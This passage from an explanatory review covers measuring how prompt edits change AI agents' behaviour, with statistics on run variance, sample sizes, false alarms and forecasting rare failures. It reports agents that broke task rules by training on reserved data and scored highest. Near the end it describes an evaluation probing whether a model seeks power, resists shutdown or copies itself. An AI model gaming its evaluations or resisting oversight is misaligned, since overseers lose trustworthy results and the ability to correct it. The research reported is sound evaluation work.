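The researchers also compared the models' scores with the answers of about 30 people per dispute. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when a straight line fitted to a model's scores predicts people's answers perfectly and 0 when it predicts nothing. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with its best form of question and the instruction-tuned Llama 70B reached 0.52, but no other model exceeded 0.27. When they used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's scores, GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

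In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and damaged the house. The policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of the people agreed.

A model that is sensitive to wording is a particular problem in law because each side wants a different answer. A lawyer could try several wordings and show the court only the answer that helped the client, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". A judge who sees only that answer can't tell how many others the lawyer discarded.

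The study doesn't show how well newer models would do. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models that, apart from GPT-4, had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, and they took each judgement from the first token of the answer. A model that reasons before answering might handle the negatives better. The study also varied the question rather than an operator's instructions, so it can't show how adding "Read contract terms in their ordinary sense" would affect a legal agent.

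### Instructions for legal agents

Legal agents already review contracts, help draft them and answer clients' questions, according to the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026). Few public studies have measured how prompt wording affects an agent's contract review or legal research. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a safety reminder on a legal agent, but they counted forbidden tool calls and didn't measure the quality of its legal work.

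Published designs show what developers want from their instructions. *ContraVis* (2026) presents a system that looks for contradictions in contracts. Its system prompt tells the model to favour high recall, which means finding as many real contradictions as possible, even if it also flags some false ones. The model must also copy its evidence from the contract word for word. A test of the high-recall instruction would have to count false alarms as well as missed contradictions.

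The choice of score could decide whether such an edit looks successful. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a model specialised in Japanese law, scores contract reviews against three to six points drawn from official commentary on each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 grades the reviews, and it covered 48% of the points when it reviewed the clauses itself. The score counts only the points covered, so adding "List every possible risk" to the instructions might raise it even if most of the new risks were trivial. A lawyer who had to read the longer list might prefer the old prompt.

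Changing the grader's instructions could also change the score it gives an identical review. A legal checklist might partly protect against this, as the list of specific faults did for Sturgeon and colleagues' grader. But the grader must still decide whether a loosely worded warning covers a point on the list.

### Caution, completeness and the cost of errors

Both fields contain tasks that software can check and tasks that require judgement.

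| Task | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a molecule's weight | Compare the answer with a calculated value | Whether the user needed a different molecule |
| Answering a diagnosis question from an exam | Use the answer key | Whether the model would ask a real patient for missing facts |
| Advising a patient | Ask a clinician to review the advice | Harm that appears later |
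| Finding contradictions in a contract | Search the contract for the quoted evidence | Contradictions that the agent never flagged |
| Finding a word's ordinary meaning | Survey ordinary speakers | How a court will decide the case |

The acceptable size of an error also varies within a field. Van Weesep and colleagues note that an error of more than 10% in a molecule's weight means the agent has the wrong compound, whereas a 10% error in how strongly a drug binds to its target can fall within normal experimental error. Instructing an agent to give approximate answers might therefore be harmless when it estimates binding strength but make its answers about molecular weight useless.

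For tasks that involve raising an alarm, the costs determine how cautious an agent should be. Let *p* be the probability that a problem is real, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a contract agent flags possible contradictions for a lawyer. Checking a false alarm takes five minutes, and missing a real contradiction adds ten hours of work later. The agent should flag anything with a probability above 5/605, or about 0.8%, of being a real contradiction, so an instruction to favour high recall suits this task well.

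Now suppose the agent emails the other party whenever it finds a contradiction, and a false accusation also takes ten hours to put right. The threshold rises to 50%. The same instruction would now make the agent send many emails it shouldn't, even though the contract and the legal question haven't changed.

The clinic's agent faces a similar choice. If it passes worrying symptoms to a nurse, a false alarm may waste a short phone call, while a missed emergency could be fatal. "If in doubt, alert the nurse" is then a sensible instruction. But if the agent can call an ambulance itself, the same readiness to act could take ambulances away from patients who need them.

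Some medical tasks need completeness instead of caution. Many questions in Meng and colleagues' tests have several correct answers, such as all the drugs linked to a disease through certain proteins. One of the system's saved procedures includes a warning not to stop after finding only some of the drugs. This helps a researcher who wants a full list of candidates to investigate. But if an agent that advises patients were told to list every linked drug, it could show them unproven or unsuitable treatments that they have no way to distinguish from the rest.

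## How well people forecast the effect of an edit

Developers edit prompts because they expect the edits to help, but there is little record of how often they are right.

### A test of forecasting skill

In a proper test, the forecaster sees the old prompt, the edit, the model and the tasks, then predicts the direction and size of the effect on a named behaviour. Researchers record the forecast before the first run, then run the agent many times with each prompt and compare the forecast with the measured effect. The forecast has to come first because people can find a plausible reason for almost any result once they know it.

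Suppose the clinic's developer forecasts the effects of three edits. These numbers are invented and in percentage points.

| Edit | Behaviour measured | Forecast | Measured effect | Error | Error of a zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be brief." | Skips a required question | 0 | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Always ask about new symptoms." | Asks about symptoms | +30 | +25 | 5 | 25 |
| "You are an expert receptionist." | Makes a correct booking | +10 | −1 | 11 | 1 |

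The developer's forecasts were off by 8 points on average. Someone who forecast no effect for every edit would have been off by about 11 points on average. The developer did better only because of the second edit, and it would take dozens of edits to distinguish skill from luck.

To test whether people can forecast differences between domains, researchers would collect a separate forecast for each one. In the invented example of the two agents that shared a prompt, plain language raised the medical score by eight points and lowered the legal score by eight. A developer who forecast an eight-point rise for both would be exactly right about medicine but off by 16 points on law.

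None of the agent experiments discussed here collected people's forecasts of an edit's effect, so the evidence on how well developers forecast is indirect. The most relevant studies compare results with what researchers or other experts expected, but these experts rarely said how large an effect they expected.

### Rules of thumb about wording

Some common beliefs about prompts are forecasts, such as the belief that a model does best with short, active sentences and common words because it saw many of them in training. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested this belief by measuring the accuracy of five models on six sets of questions. They used 550 prompts in parallel sets that differed in one feature at a time. For example, they changed "Do you find this movie review positive?" to "Did you find..." or "Is this movie review found positive?"

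A sensible theory of how models learn led to several wrong forecasts about the wording of prompts. Questions and orders usually worked better than statements, as expected. However, active sentences had no general advantage over passive ones, and rare synonyms often worked better than common words. The present tense was also expected to help, but OPT-IML 30B judged film reviews correctly about 90% of the time with present-tense prompts and 96% with past- or future-tense ones. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these results are not a good basis for choosing a tense today.

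Politeness is another popular subject of advice. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt opened with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

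GPT-4o did about 60 percentage points better with the polite wording on one question and about 60 points better with the command on another. Chance might produce a gap of 20 points somewhere among 198 questions, but not one of 60. The model was set to pick the most probable token each time, which probably widened the gaps on questions where two answers were nearly tied.

These differences largely cancelled out across all the questions. The share that GPT-4o answered correctly in every run was the same with both wordings. The share it answered correctly in most runs was about 4 percentage points higher with the command, but that difference could be chance. For GPT-4o mini, the share answered correctly in most runs was nearly 7 points higher with "Please". Meincke and colleagues could not explain why particular questions favoured one wording. A person who forecast no average effect would have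 been roughly right, but could not have said which questions would change. The differences may not cancel out for an agent that handles the same few requests every day.

The other two prompts tested an instruction about the form of the answer. Removing the instruction lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. Earlier research had suggested that such instructions can hold a model back, so a developer who knew that research might have expected a gain. The share answered correctly in most runs changed by only about 1.5 points, up for one model and down for the other, which could be chance. A forecast therefore has to specify the score as well as the edit.

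### Instructions from expert forecasters

People with real expertise in a task might be better at writing instructions for it. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this for the task of predicting world events. They gave models 100 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections and price changes, all with answers that became known only after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score:

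Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

In the first experiment, the researchers used four models to compare 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Some prompts came from research on language models and others from research on human judgement. In the main analysis, only two prompts had an effect distinguishable from zero, and both made the forecasts worse. One told the model to start from a prior probability and update it on the evidence, a standard method in statistics, and raised the Brier score by 0.030. The other told the model to propose several answers, evaluate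 them and select the best, and raised the score by 0.033. The researchers had not expected either result.

A simpler analysis gave more favorable results for three prompts, including one about how often similar events had happened in the past, with improvements of 0.015 to 0.019. It deserves less weight because it did not account for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data.

The second experiment added two reasoning models and tested 18 longer prompts. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had written one of them for an earlier benchmark. Its instructions were to give the odds of an event, think of two or three related statements, estimate new odds if each were true, and then settle on a final answer. This prompt raised the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.023. The models' average score was about 0.21, which is 0.04 better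 than answering 50% every time, so the prompt erased roughly half of that advantage.

The harm is less certain than that figure suggests. The simpler analysis put it at 0.016, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The researchers had also changed the prompt's output format and moved the question to the end, which may have affected the result. Still, there is no evidence that the experts' instructions helped. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting is different from knowing how a model will respond to a description of their method.

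The second experiment also shows how hard it is to forecast the effect of combined edits from their separate effects. In the main analysis of the first experiment, asking for past frequencies and asking for step-by-step reasoning each improved the score by 0.011. If the effects added up, the two together would improve it by 0.022, but the combined prompt had an effect of 0.000. Some of the shortfall is probably due to selection, since Schoenegger and colleagues chose these prompts for their good results, which are often partly luck.

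### Why the best prompt can look wrong

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such surprises by studying programs that predict sequences of coin flips, a setting simple enough to calculate. In their simplest example, every training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. A user wants the program to predict flips of the 70% coin, but can prompt it only with a short series of flips.

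The obvious prompt is a series with about 70% heads, because that is what the 70% coin usually produces. The best prompt is all heads. The program treats the prompt as evidence about which coin it is dealing with, and the probability that it assigns to the 70% coin is:

w = 1 / (1 + (0.2/0.7)ʰ × (0.8/0.3)ᵗ)

Here *h* is the number of heads in the prompt and *t* is the number of tails. Each head multiplies the second term by about 0.29, which raises *w*. Each tail multiplies it by about 2.67, which lowers *w*, because tails are much more common with the 20% coin. The program then predicts heads with probability 0.7*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*).

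| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, 1 tail | 82.1% | 61.1% |
| 3 heads | 97.7% | 68.9% |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 99.7% | 69.9% |
| 10 heads | over 99.9% | 70.0% |

The all-heads prompt can't push the prediction above 70%, even though it looks like a request for heads every time, because no coin in the program's training data had a higher rate. If training had included coins of every bias equally, ten heads would make the program predict heads with 92% probability. Seven heads and three tails would give 67%, much closer to what the user wanted. The better prompt therefore depends on the training data, and a user who doesn't know that data can't tell which prompt to choose. Developers who write prompts for commercial models usually don't know the training data either.

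Expert demonstrations had the same weakness in a harder task. The researchers trained programs on records of players choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds, with skill ranging from random choice to an expert strategy. Each prompt showed eight choices and their payouts, and the program then played a new pair of machines for 300 turns. The program won less with the expert's demonstrations, which should have made it play like an expert, than with the best prompt, which the researchers found by trying every possibility. A prompt that one researcher had designed by intuition also did worse than the best one. The best prompts showed a player who hardly explored and kept choosing the machine that paid more.

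Unlike commercial models, these programs were not trained to follow instructions, so a plain request is more likely to work on a commercial model than the coin example implies. Wenliang and colleagues warn that their results on binary sequences cannot be used to predict how large language models behave. They also tested prompts for film reviews, using language models they had trained further on such reviews. The best prompt for a positive or negative review did not always express that sentiment. With a test set of 250 reviews, they rarely identified the best prompt, and they needed about 1,700 to find it half the time.

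### Extending a result from one task to another

Developers often try an edit on a few tasks and assume the result will hold for others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied a similar inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to puzzles.

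Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, because people saw no connection between them. The revisions people did make to their estimates followed consistent patterns. Given one pair that led to a revision and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the survey identified which was which 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one.

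The models' abilities did not follow the patterns people expected. In one example, people saw Llama 2 70B work out who was playing in which position after a series of swaps in a football team. They became more confident that it could solve an almost identically worded problem, but it got that one wrong. In another example, the model answered a question about consumption and saving correctly, then failed at basic arithmetic.

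To compare models, the researchers gave credit for confidence in correct answers and for doubt about wrong ones:

credit = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever a correct answer seems more likely than not, while an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.569 when α was 1, the highest of eight models, and 0.379 when α was 99, the lowest.

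Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident in the most capable models when errors have serious consequences. The evidence for that reversal is thin, because all eight scores at the strict setting lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The researchers also estimated these scores from 500 pairs of questions, using the small model's predictions in place of real people's answers.

The survey covered questions rather than prompt edits, and the participants were not developers. It is most useful as a warning against assuming that similar tasks will have similar results. If a model can solve one football puzzle and fail the next, a developer who sees an edit improve the review of a lease can't safely assume it will improve the review of a loan agreement.

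### Whether models forecast better

Developers could ask a language model to forecast an edit's effect. Two recent studies tested models on a related task, predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. Neither study varied an agent's instructions, so their findings apply here only by analogy.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the one described above. They gave five current models a working program, its score and a proposed change to its code, and asked them to predict the new score. They compared the predictions with the actual results of 269 changes across eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. The R² between its predictions and the results was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and 0.13.

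The figures for direction may overstate how well people can predict whether an ordinary edit will help or hurt. To get a mixture of results, the researchers asked that half of the changes be designed to worsen the score, and some of those may have been easy to recognise. Developers intend nearly all of their prompt edits to help, so a forecaster would not have that clue.

All five models predicted smaller changes than the largest ones that occurred. When the actual improvement was two standard deviations of the results on a task, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that models underestimate large changes. But a developer has only the prediction and needs to know what change usually follows it. By that measure, Opus's predictions were slightly too large. The line fitted to predicted against actual changes had a slope of 0.61, which together with the R² of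 0.49 implies that actual changes averaged about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8, of the predicted ones.

Forecast accuracy also varied between tasks, so good forecasts on one task did not guarantee good forecasts on another. Opus's R² was 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another.

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people predict the results of machine-learning experiments. Each of its 500 questions described an artificial dataset and three ways to train a small neural network on it, and the task was to pick the one that would work best. The leading models answered about 76% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 of the questions, averaged 51%, and the best of them scored 66%.

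One part of the study, which closely resembles the problem of domains, used pairs of questions with the same three options but different datasets. When the change of dataset also changed the right answer, the models' accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%. That is no better than 50%, the most anyone could get by ignoring the dataset and giving the same answer both times. The models changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of all pairs. If they have the same habit with prompts, they may judge whether an instruction is good in general and pay too little attention to where it will apply.

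Longer reasoning did not reliably help, but a record of past results did. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 build a list of rules and track which ones led to correct answers. With 20 of those rules, GPT-4o, a much older model, performed almost as well as Opus 5 did without them. A company that recorded its forecasts and results for prompt edits might be able to build a similar list, though nobody in these studies tried it.

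### An instruction with a predictable effect

Some prompt edits almost always have the effect their writers expect. Models that repair code often rewrite parts that already work. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a bug that a one-line change would have fixed, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The researchers tested whether adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request would reduce this rewriting.

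They took 400 short Python functions, inserted one or two small bugs into each, and measured how much more each model changed than it needed to:

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(smallest repair, faulty code)

Here *d* is the number of tokens that differ between two versions, divided by the length of the longer one. If a function has 100 tokens, the bug affects two of them and the model changes 22, the excess is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. Three experienced programmers compared pairs of repairs. In 95% of the pairs with a clear preference, most of them found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review.

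The clause lowered the excess in all 50 model settings, many of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. The average excess fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The improvement persisted when Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs and reworded the clause.

The size of the reduction depended on how much each model had been rewriting. GPT-5.5 with a high level of reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small repairs, hardly changed. A developer who had measured the starting levels could have forecast that difference. The effect on correctness was harder to forecast. The share of repairs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 points on average but did not rise in 10 of the 50 settings.

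The clause was part of the user's request, and each task required a single function in a single response. A long run that changes many files could give a different result. All the tasks were in programming, so the study shows that the effect is consistent across models but not whether it holds in other domains.

### Which effects are easier to forecast

The preservation clause names the behaviour that the researchers measured. Other edits that did this, such as Cartagena and Teixeira's safety reminder and Weinberger and Hozez's request for several approaches, also had effects in a consistent direction. Politeness, expert roles and advice on how to reason affect accuracy only indirectly. For such edits, a forecast of little or no average effect has been right more often than a forecast of improvement.

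Even a direct instruction can backfire. For example, urging DeepSeek to use its tools made it use them less. The direction of an instruction's effect is easiest to forecast when the model can easily do what the instruction asks, does not already do it in most runs, and has no competing instruction.

The size of an edit's effect is harder to forecast, and even the safety reminder's effect varied widely between models and domains. The rate of a behavior before the edit limits how far that rate can rise or fall. Results from the same model on similar tasks are probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the wording of the edit.

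Developers should be least confident in their forecasts for behaviour the edit doesn't mention, such as tool use when the edit concerns only the form of the answer, and for domains where they haven't tested the edit. To forecast its effect in a new domain, they also need to know what users and reviewers there value.

These suggestions come from results that were already known, so they could fail on new edits. A developer can check them with little extra work by writing down a forecast before each planned test and comparing its error with the error of a forecast of no effect.

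## What many runs show that a few do not

To check a forecast, a developer has to measure what the edit did. A few runs rarely give a reliable answer, because even runs with the same setup can produce different results.

### Differences between identical runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measured how much an agent's behavior varies when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The tasks included sending an email, finding a free hour in a calendar and adding up the value of a company's stock. The system prompt stayed the same, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between a model's runs of one task came from the model.

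For each pair of runs, the study compared the order of the tool calls:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence)

Suppose the clinic's agent searches the calendar once and then books in one run, but searches twice before booking in another. Adding one call to the first sequence gives the second, which has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. In the study, this similarity averaged 87%. The details that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less well, at 69%, and fewer than 5% of final messages were identical. A developer who tries the old and new prompts once each will therefore almost always see some difference, even if the edit had no effect.

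Many of these differences are harmless. The study found no clear link between variation in the details and success. The order of tool calls was more closely linked to success. When a model's tool calls on a task were at least 90% similar across runs, it completed the task correctly in 90% of runs, compared with 61% when they were less similar. Hard tasks may cause both erratic tool calls and failures, so this doesn't show that inconsistency makes agents fail.

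The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that develop web applications, repeated its full test three times for several models. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had standard deviations of about 0.025, or 25 times the gap between the two models' scores. Fable 5's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

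Results still vary between runs when the model always picks the most probable token, as the two runs on the Django task showed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* made ten passes through 500 coding tasks with each of 12 combinations of model, harness and randomness setting. The best and worst passes for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even in the six combinations where the model always picked the most probable token. That setting also cut one agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a developer who uses it only to get steadier results may be measuring a different agent from the one users get.

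A comparison based on only a few runs can favor the worse option. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six combinations of harness and model 52 times. When they compared three runs of one harness with three of another, using the same model, the weaker harness came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. If the two had been equally good, each would have led half the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they saw between harnesses would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They didn't vary the prompt, but a prompt edit with an equally small effect would be just as hard to detect.

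### How many runs a comparison needs

When each run either succeeds or fails, a standard formula gives the number of independent runs that each prompt needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with the old and new prompts.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means that the test will report a difference 5% of the time when the edit has no effect.
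- z₂ is 0.842 for a power of 80%, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. The first part of the formula is 2.802², or 7.85, so:

n = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² = 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

The developer needs about 2,940 runs with the old prompt and another 2,940 with the new one. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller.

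| Fall in success rate | Runs needed with each prompt |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

The clinic's developer made 200 runs with each prompt. The share of runs with a skipped question was 20% without "Be brief." and 28% with it. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is from just below zero to about 16 points. If the true effect is eight points, a test of this size would detect it slightly less than half the time. The developer would need about 440 runs with each prompt to reach 80% power.

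### Testing both prompts on the same tasks

A developer can often manage with fewer runs by testing both prompts on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If one run with each prompt produces the same result, the difference for that task is zero. Only tasks where one prompt succeeds and the other fails add to the variation, and the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *d* is the share of tasks on which the two results differ, and δ is the effect, here 0.03. If the developer tested the two prompts on unrelated tasks and paired the tasks at random, the results would differ in 33.8% of pairs, and the formula would again give 2,940. If both prompts ran on the same tasks, only the old prompt might succeed on 6.5% of them and only the new prompt on 3.5%. Then *d* is 10%, and about 860 tasks are enough.

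The saving comes from tasks that are easy or hard with both prompts. If every task had the same chance of success, the two prompts' results would differ as often on the same task as on unrelated tasks, and pairing would save nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practical, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. This overlap is probably greater between two versions of a prompt for the same model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models, which could help a developer choose among several versions of a prompt.

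A developer who doesn't have 860 tasks may be tempted to use ten simulated patients and run each of them 86 times. This produces the same number of runs but much less information about other patients. In Miller's framework, the uncertainty has two sources:

variance of the measured effect = (ω² + σ²/K) / n

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number of runs per task with each prompt, ω² measures how much the true effect varies between tasks, and σ² measures the random variation between runs, summed over the two prompts. Running the same tasks more times reduces only σ²/K.

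Suppose the effect of "Be brief." varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of ten points. With ten patients, however many times each is run, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, more than the three-point effect the developer hopes to detect. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

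Analysts who count repeated runs as separate tasks will think their results are more precise than they are. They can make the same mistake with different tasks that share material. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large when he accounted for correlated results among questions about the same passage.

Repeating a small set of tasks does show whether the edit changed the agent's behaviour on those particular tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* takes this approach with 500 coding tasks and estimates that, for each agent, detecting a two-point improvement typically takes nine passes through the set (4,500 runs) and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 (18,000 runs).

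### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose an edit raises the success rate by five points in medicine and lowers it by five in law. The average effect depends on how many requests come from each domain:

average effect = share of medical requests × 5 − share of legal requests × 5

If the two domains receive equal traffic, the average is zero, as it was for the plain-language instruction. If 80% of requests are medical, the average is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, so the edit looks like an improvement even though legal users still lose five points. If the company wins more legal clients and the mix reverses to 20% medical and 80% legal, the average falls to −3 points with no further change to the prompt.

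A test that follows the 80:20 mix contains few legal requests, which makes the harm hard to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 legal runs with each prompt, so the developer would need about 5,450 runs with each prompt across both domains. Running extra legal tasks and analysing them separately would require fewer runs.

Showing that an edit's effect differs between domains takes more runs than measuring it in one domain. The difference between two effects combines the random variation of four success rates, two in each domain. With rates near 80%, detecting a three-point difference between the effects takes about 5,900 independent runs for each prompt in each domain. That total is four times the number needed to detect a three-point effect in a single domain.

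When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched their agents to a larger model, the average score rose by 0.0091, but the gain was 0.0152 in one harness, pi, and 0.0055 in another, OpenCode. With about 50 runs of each combination, they could distinguish the two gains. When they scored the same finished programs on flights from a later year, pi still gained more, but chance could explain the difference.

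An average can also depend on a single task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing such agents, describes a run in which one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on a group of tasks, but by 0.300 on one of them. A developer who saw only the average could mistake one lucky result for a general improvement.

### False alarms from many comparisons

The obvious response to misleading averages is to test many groups of tasks separately, but every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an edit has no effect anywhere, and the developer tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level. The chance that at least one test reports a difference is:

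1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

About half of those false alarms would look like improvements. If the developer worries only about harm, each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one among 20 is still 40%. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the same runs appear in several groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower, but false alarms are more likely to occur together.

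The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the developer would act only on a p-value below 0.0025. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the edit had no effect. With this stricter limit, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 5,600 runs per prompt in each group, up from 2,940.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, offers two less demanding corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20, then reports the *k* smallest.

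Suppose the two smallest of 20 p-values are 0.003 and 0.004 and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's method reports neither, because 0.003 is greater than 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg method reports both, because 0.004 is below 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. If missing a harmful change would do serious harm, a developer might prefer the second method and then rerun the two groups on new tasks. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of each effect's size, since the most extreme of 20 results is often extreme partly by luck.

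These corrections fail if the developer counts only the comparisons that looked interesting. *evalci* therefore applies them to every comparison it has made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that picking the best of several runs after seeing the scores creates the same problem.

The highest score may also come from an agent that broke the rules. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of 312 finished programs broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file reserved for checking the results. The seven highest-scoring programs were all among those ten.

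### Failures too rare for a test to show

Ten failures in 312 runs is about 3%, and a developer who made only three runs would have a 91% chance of seeing none. Many failures that matter are much rarer. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, makes that chance equal to 5%:

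(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the rate could be 1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 requests. To rule out more than one failure in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. The test requests must also resemble the ones users will send. If the 300 runs consist of ten requests repeated 30 times, the developer learns little about how the agent handles other requests.

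It is even harder to tell whether an edit has made a rare failure more common. Detecting an increase from one failure per 1,000 runs to two takes about 23,500 runs with each prompt.

### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of failures that a test is too small to show. Their method starts from the fact that some requests are more likely than others to cause a failure. A request's elicitation probability is the probability that one response to it will show a given behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of 2% will probably look safe in a test with one response, but it is much riskier than one with a probability of 0.0001%.

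The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each request in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one request in 10,000 or 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

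In an invented example with a test set of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1% and the highest is 10%. For simplicity, the line passes through just those two points.

| Share of requests at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.53 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |
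| 1 in 100,000 | 0.55 | 56% | Forecast |

No request in the test caused a failure more than 10% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to cause failures in most responses.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three mathematical forms. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this form. They argue that this is plausible, but rely mainly on how well the forecasts work.

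One of their experiments varied the system prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, varying in tone and level of detail, for assistants in 21 domains such as sales, medicine and education. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable action and one in which it sought power, resisted being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would accept a temporary shutdown for necessary updates. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose the unacceptable action with a given system prompt.

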